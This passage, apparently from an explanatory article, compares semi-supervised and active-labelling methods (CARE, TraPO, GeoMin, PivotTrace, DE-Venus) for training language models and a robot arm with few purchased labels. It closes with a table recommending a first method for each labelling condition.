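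The same pattern appeared outside mathematics. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common software framework for these methods and tests them on loan applications, where a model has to choose the right range for a customer's credit limit. The test used 500 labelled applications and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Scores are scaled so that training on the labelled applications alone gets 100. Adding unfiltered majority votes scored 97, as did rewarding the model's confidence, while TraPO scored 111 and GeoMin 114. The absolute scores are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether 14 points is a large improvement.

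### Which parts of CARE help

CARE differs from the baselines in how it selects labels, which votes it relies on and which questions it discards. The ablations remove one part of CARE at a time, which separates the effects of some of these differences.

Removing the trusted votes lowered accuracy on all three Qwen models. This is the study's clearest evidence that unlabelled questions can help, because labels and discarding stayed in place. Accuracy also fell when CARE picked untrusted questions at random for labelling, which supports active selection, since the rest of the system was unchanged. A version that predicted the gap directly, without first predicting the number of correct attempts, also did worse. Two refinements to the classifiers' training made little difference.

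The best share of questions on which to trust the votes depended on the model. With the smallest model, the first classifier was less accurate, and trusting the votes on more than a tenth of the questions introduced too many errors. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with a quarter of the questions.

Larger budgets also helped. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling once it could obtain 40% of the answers. Whether the remaining answers are worth obtaining depends on the model. Going from the 20% budget to the full set would have added 4.1 points on the 4-billion-parameter model but only 1.0 on the 8-billion one. Each point would have required roughly 2,600 to 3,400 more answers on the 4-billion model, depending on how many different questions CARE had already asked about, and more than 10,000 on the 8-billion model.

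### Choosing questions before training starts

CARE requests labels throughout training. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) presents PivotTrace, which chooses all the questions to label before training, based on a single attempt by the model at each one. PivotTrace counts the points in each attempt where the model drops one line of reasoning and begins another, and a higher count suggests a less reliable answer. A program can find these points as peaks in the model's attention, which determines how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones, because later words repeatedly draw on them.

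To decide how to handle each question based on its count, the researchers first bought answers for 100 questions spread across the ranking. Of roughly 14,000 questions, they then discarded the 42% in the range where the model was usually right, used majority votes for the 29% where its accuracy was between about 30% and 70%, and bought answers for the 29% where its accuracy was lower.

With 4,136 answers and votes for all the other questions, PivotTrace reached 48.9% in mathematics, compared with 46.3% for random selection. Doubling the number of random answers to 8,272 raised random selection to only 47.7%. Five other measures of uncertainty beat random selection by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Discarding the easy questions raised PivotTrace to 49.5%, slightly above the 49.2% from full labelling, and training reached that level in 160 updates instead of 440.

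PivotTrace discards the questions that the model finds easiest, whereas CARE keeps those and discards doubtful ones. The advantage formula partly reconciles the two approaches. If all eight attempts give the same correct answer, their advantages are zero, so dropping the question saves time without losing any training signal. CARE's gains from its trusted questions must therefore come from those where the majority is right but some attempts still fail.

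TraPO, GeoMin, PivotTrace and DE-Venus come from overlapping teams at Zhejiang University and Ant Group. The averages *DE-Venus* reports for these methods match those in the earlier papers to the decimal, so they are not an independent replication. The one exception is full labelling on general reasoning tests, where *DE-Venus* reports 69.0% and the earlier table has 70.0%. The 70.0% figure is consistent with the individual scores in the earlier table, and using it turns GeoMin's reported 0.5-point lead over full labelling into a 0.5-point deficit.

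A method can also look weaker in later comparisons. Yang and colleagues reported that TraPO, given about a tenth of the answers, outperformed training with all of them. In the GeoMin experiment, which used a different model and different questions but a similar share of answers, TraPO scored 2.9 points below training with all the answers.

### When some of the purchased labels are wrong

In another DE-Venus experiment, the researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of the true answers with wrong ones. Some were answers the model would hardly ever produce, and others were its own mistakes, which are more harmful because training then rewards the attempts that repeat them. A rater makes the second kind of error when they mark a table as tidy because the broken glass is out of sight.

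Online label refinement starts with the given answers and tracks the model's majority answer during training. If the majority answer stays the same and becomes steadily more common, it replaces the given one. Refinement improved accuracy over ordinary training at every noise level. With half of the given answers wrong, it raised mathematics accuracy by 8.8 points when the errors were implausible and by 6.4 when they were plausible. With 90% plausible errors, accuracy collapsed under both methods.

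The robot arm task has no majority answer for correcting a score. The closest equivalent is to have a second rater watch some episodes, which uses part of the label budget.

### From exact answers to human ratings

A rater's score is noisier than an exact answer and covers a single episode instead of every attempt at a question. CARE's first classifier predicts whether a pseudo-label is right rather than grading how good an episode was. The robot arm's designers could copy the three-way split but would need a different measure of how useful a label is.

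The obvious substitute has a flaw. Suppose the predictor gives an episode a probability p of being tidy and uses p as its payoff. A true score of 1 or 0 changes the learning signal by 1 − p or p, so the expected size of the change is

p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · p = 2p(1 − p).

The quantity 2p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5 for both the unfamiliar teapot and the upside-down cups, so it does not distinguish between them. CARE avoids this problem when answers are exact, because repeating a question always gives the same answer. With human raters, the designers would have to replace 2p(1 − p) with a measure of disagreement or information gain, and no one has tested CARE in that form.

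### A first choice of method

The table gives a starting point for each of several common conditions, and more than one row can apply at once. For the robot arm with three-hour inspections, the designers could begin with a supervised predictor and random labels, spread the labels over several rounds, and switch to active selection only if a replay on labels that take less time to collect shows a gain.

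| Condition | First choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A label costs little more than an episode | Score everything | Inference from the cost formula |
| A label takes hours, and the query rule has passed a replay test | Active selection, with some random labels for testing | Inference from the cost formula; the gains in published tests vary |
| Labels are expensive, and no test separates good pseudo-labels from bad | Train on the labelled cases alone | Evidence from mathematics and loan decisions |
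| Large pool of questions with exact answers | Train on labelled questions first, then add votes that pass a filter learned from true answers | Evidence from GeoMin, with partial support from CARE; the developers tested their own methods |
| Large pool of recordings, one human score per episode | Supervised predictor with random labels, less weight on uncertain estimates | Mostly inference; MemReward's gains with exact answers are the nearest evidence |
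| Large pool of recordings, but only successes have labels | Semi-supervised predictor that treats unlabelled steps as failures | Evidence from a simulated robot arm |
| Small pool, most of it worth labelling | Random labels | Inference from the limit on what selection can gain |
| Raters often disagree | Random labels, some of them scored twice | Inference; evidence that entropy selection does poorly with noisy labels |
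| Rare failures that an outside signal can detect | Label the cases that the predictor rates highly but the signal contradicts | Evidence from steps in mathematical solutions; inference for robots |
| The policy keeps changing | Buy labels in every round, part of them at random, and refit the predictor | Evidence from Atari games and real robots for fresh labels; inference for the random share |
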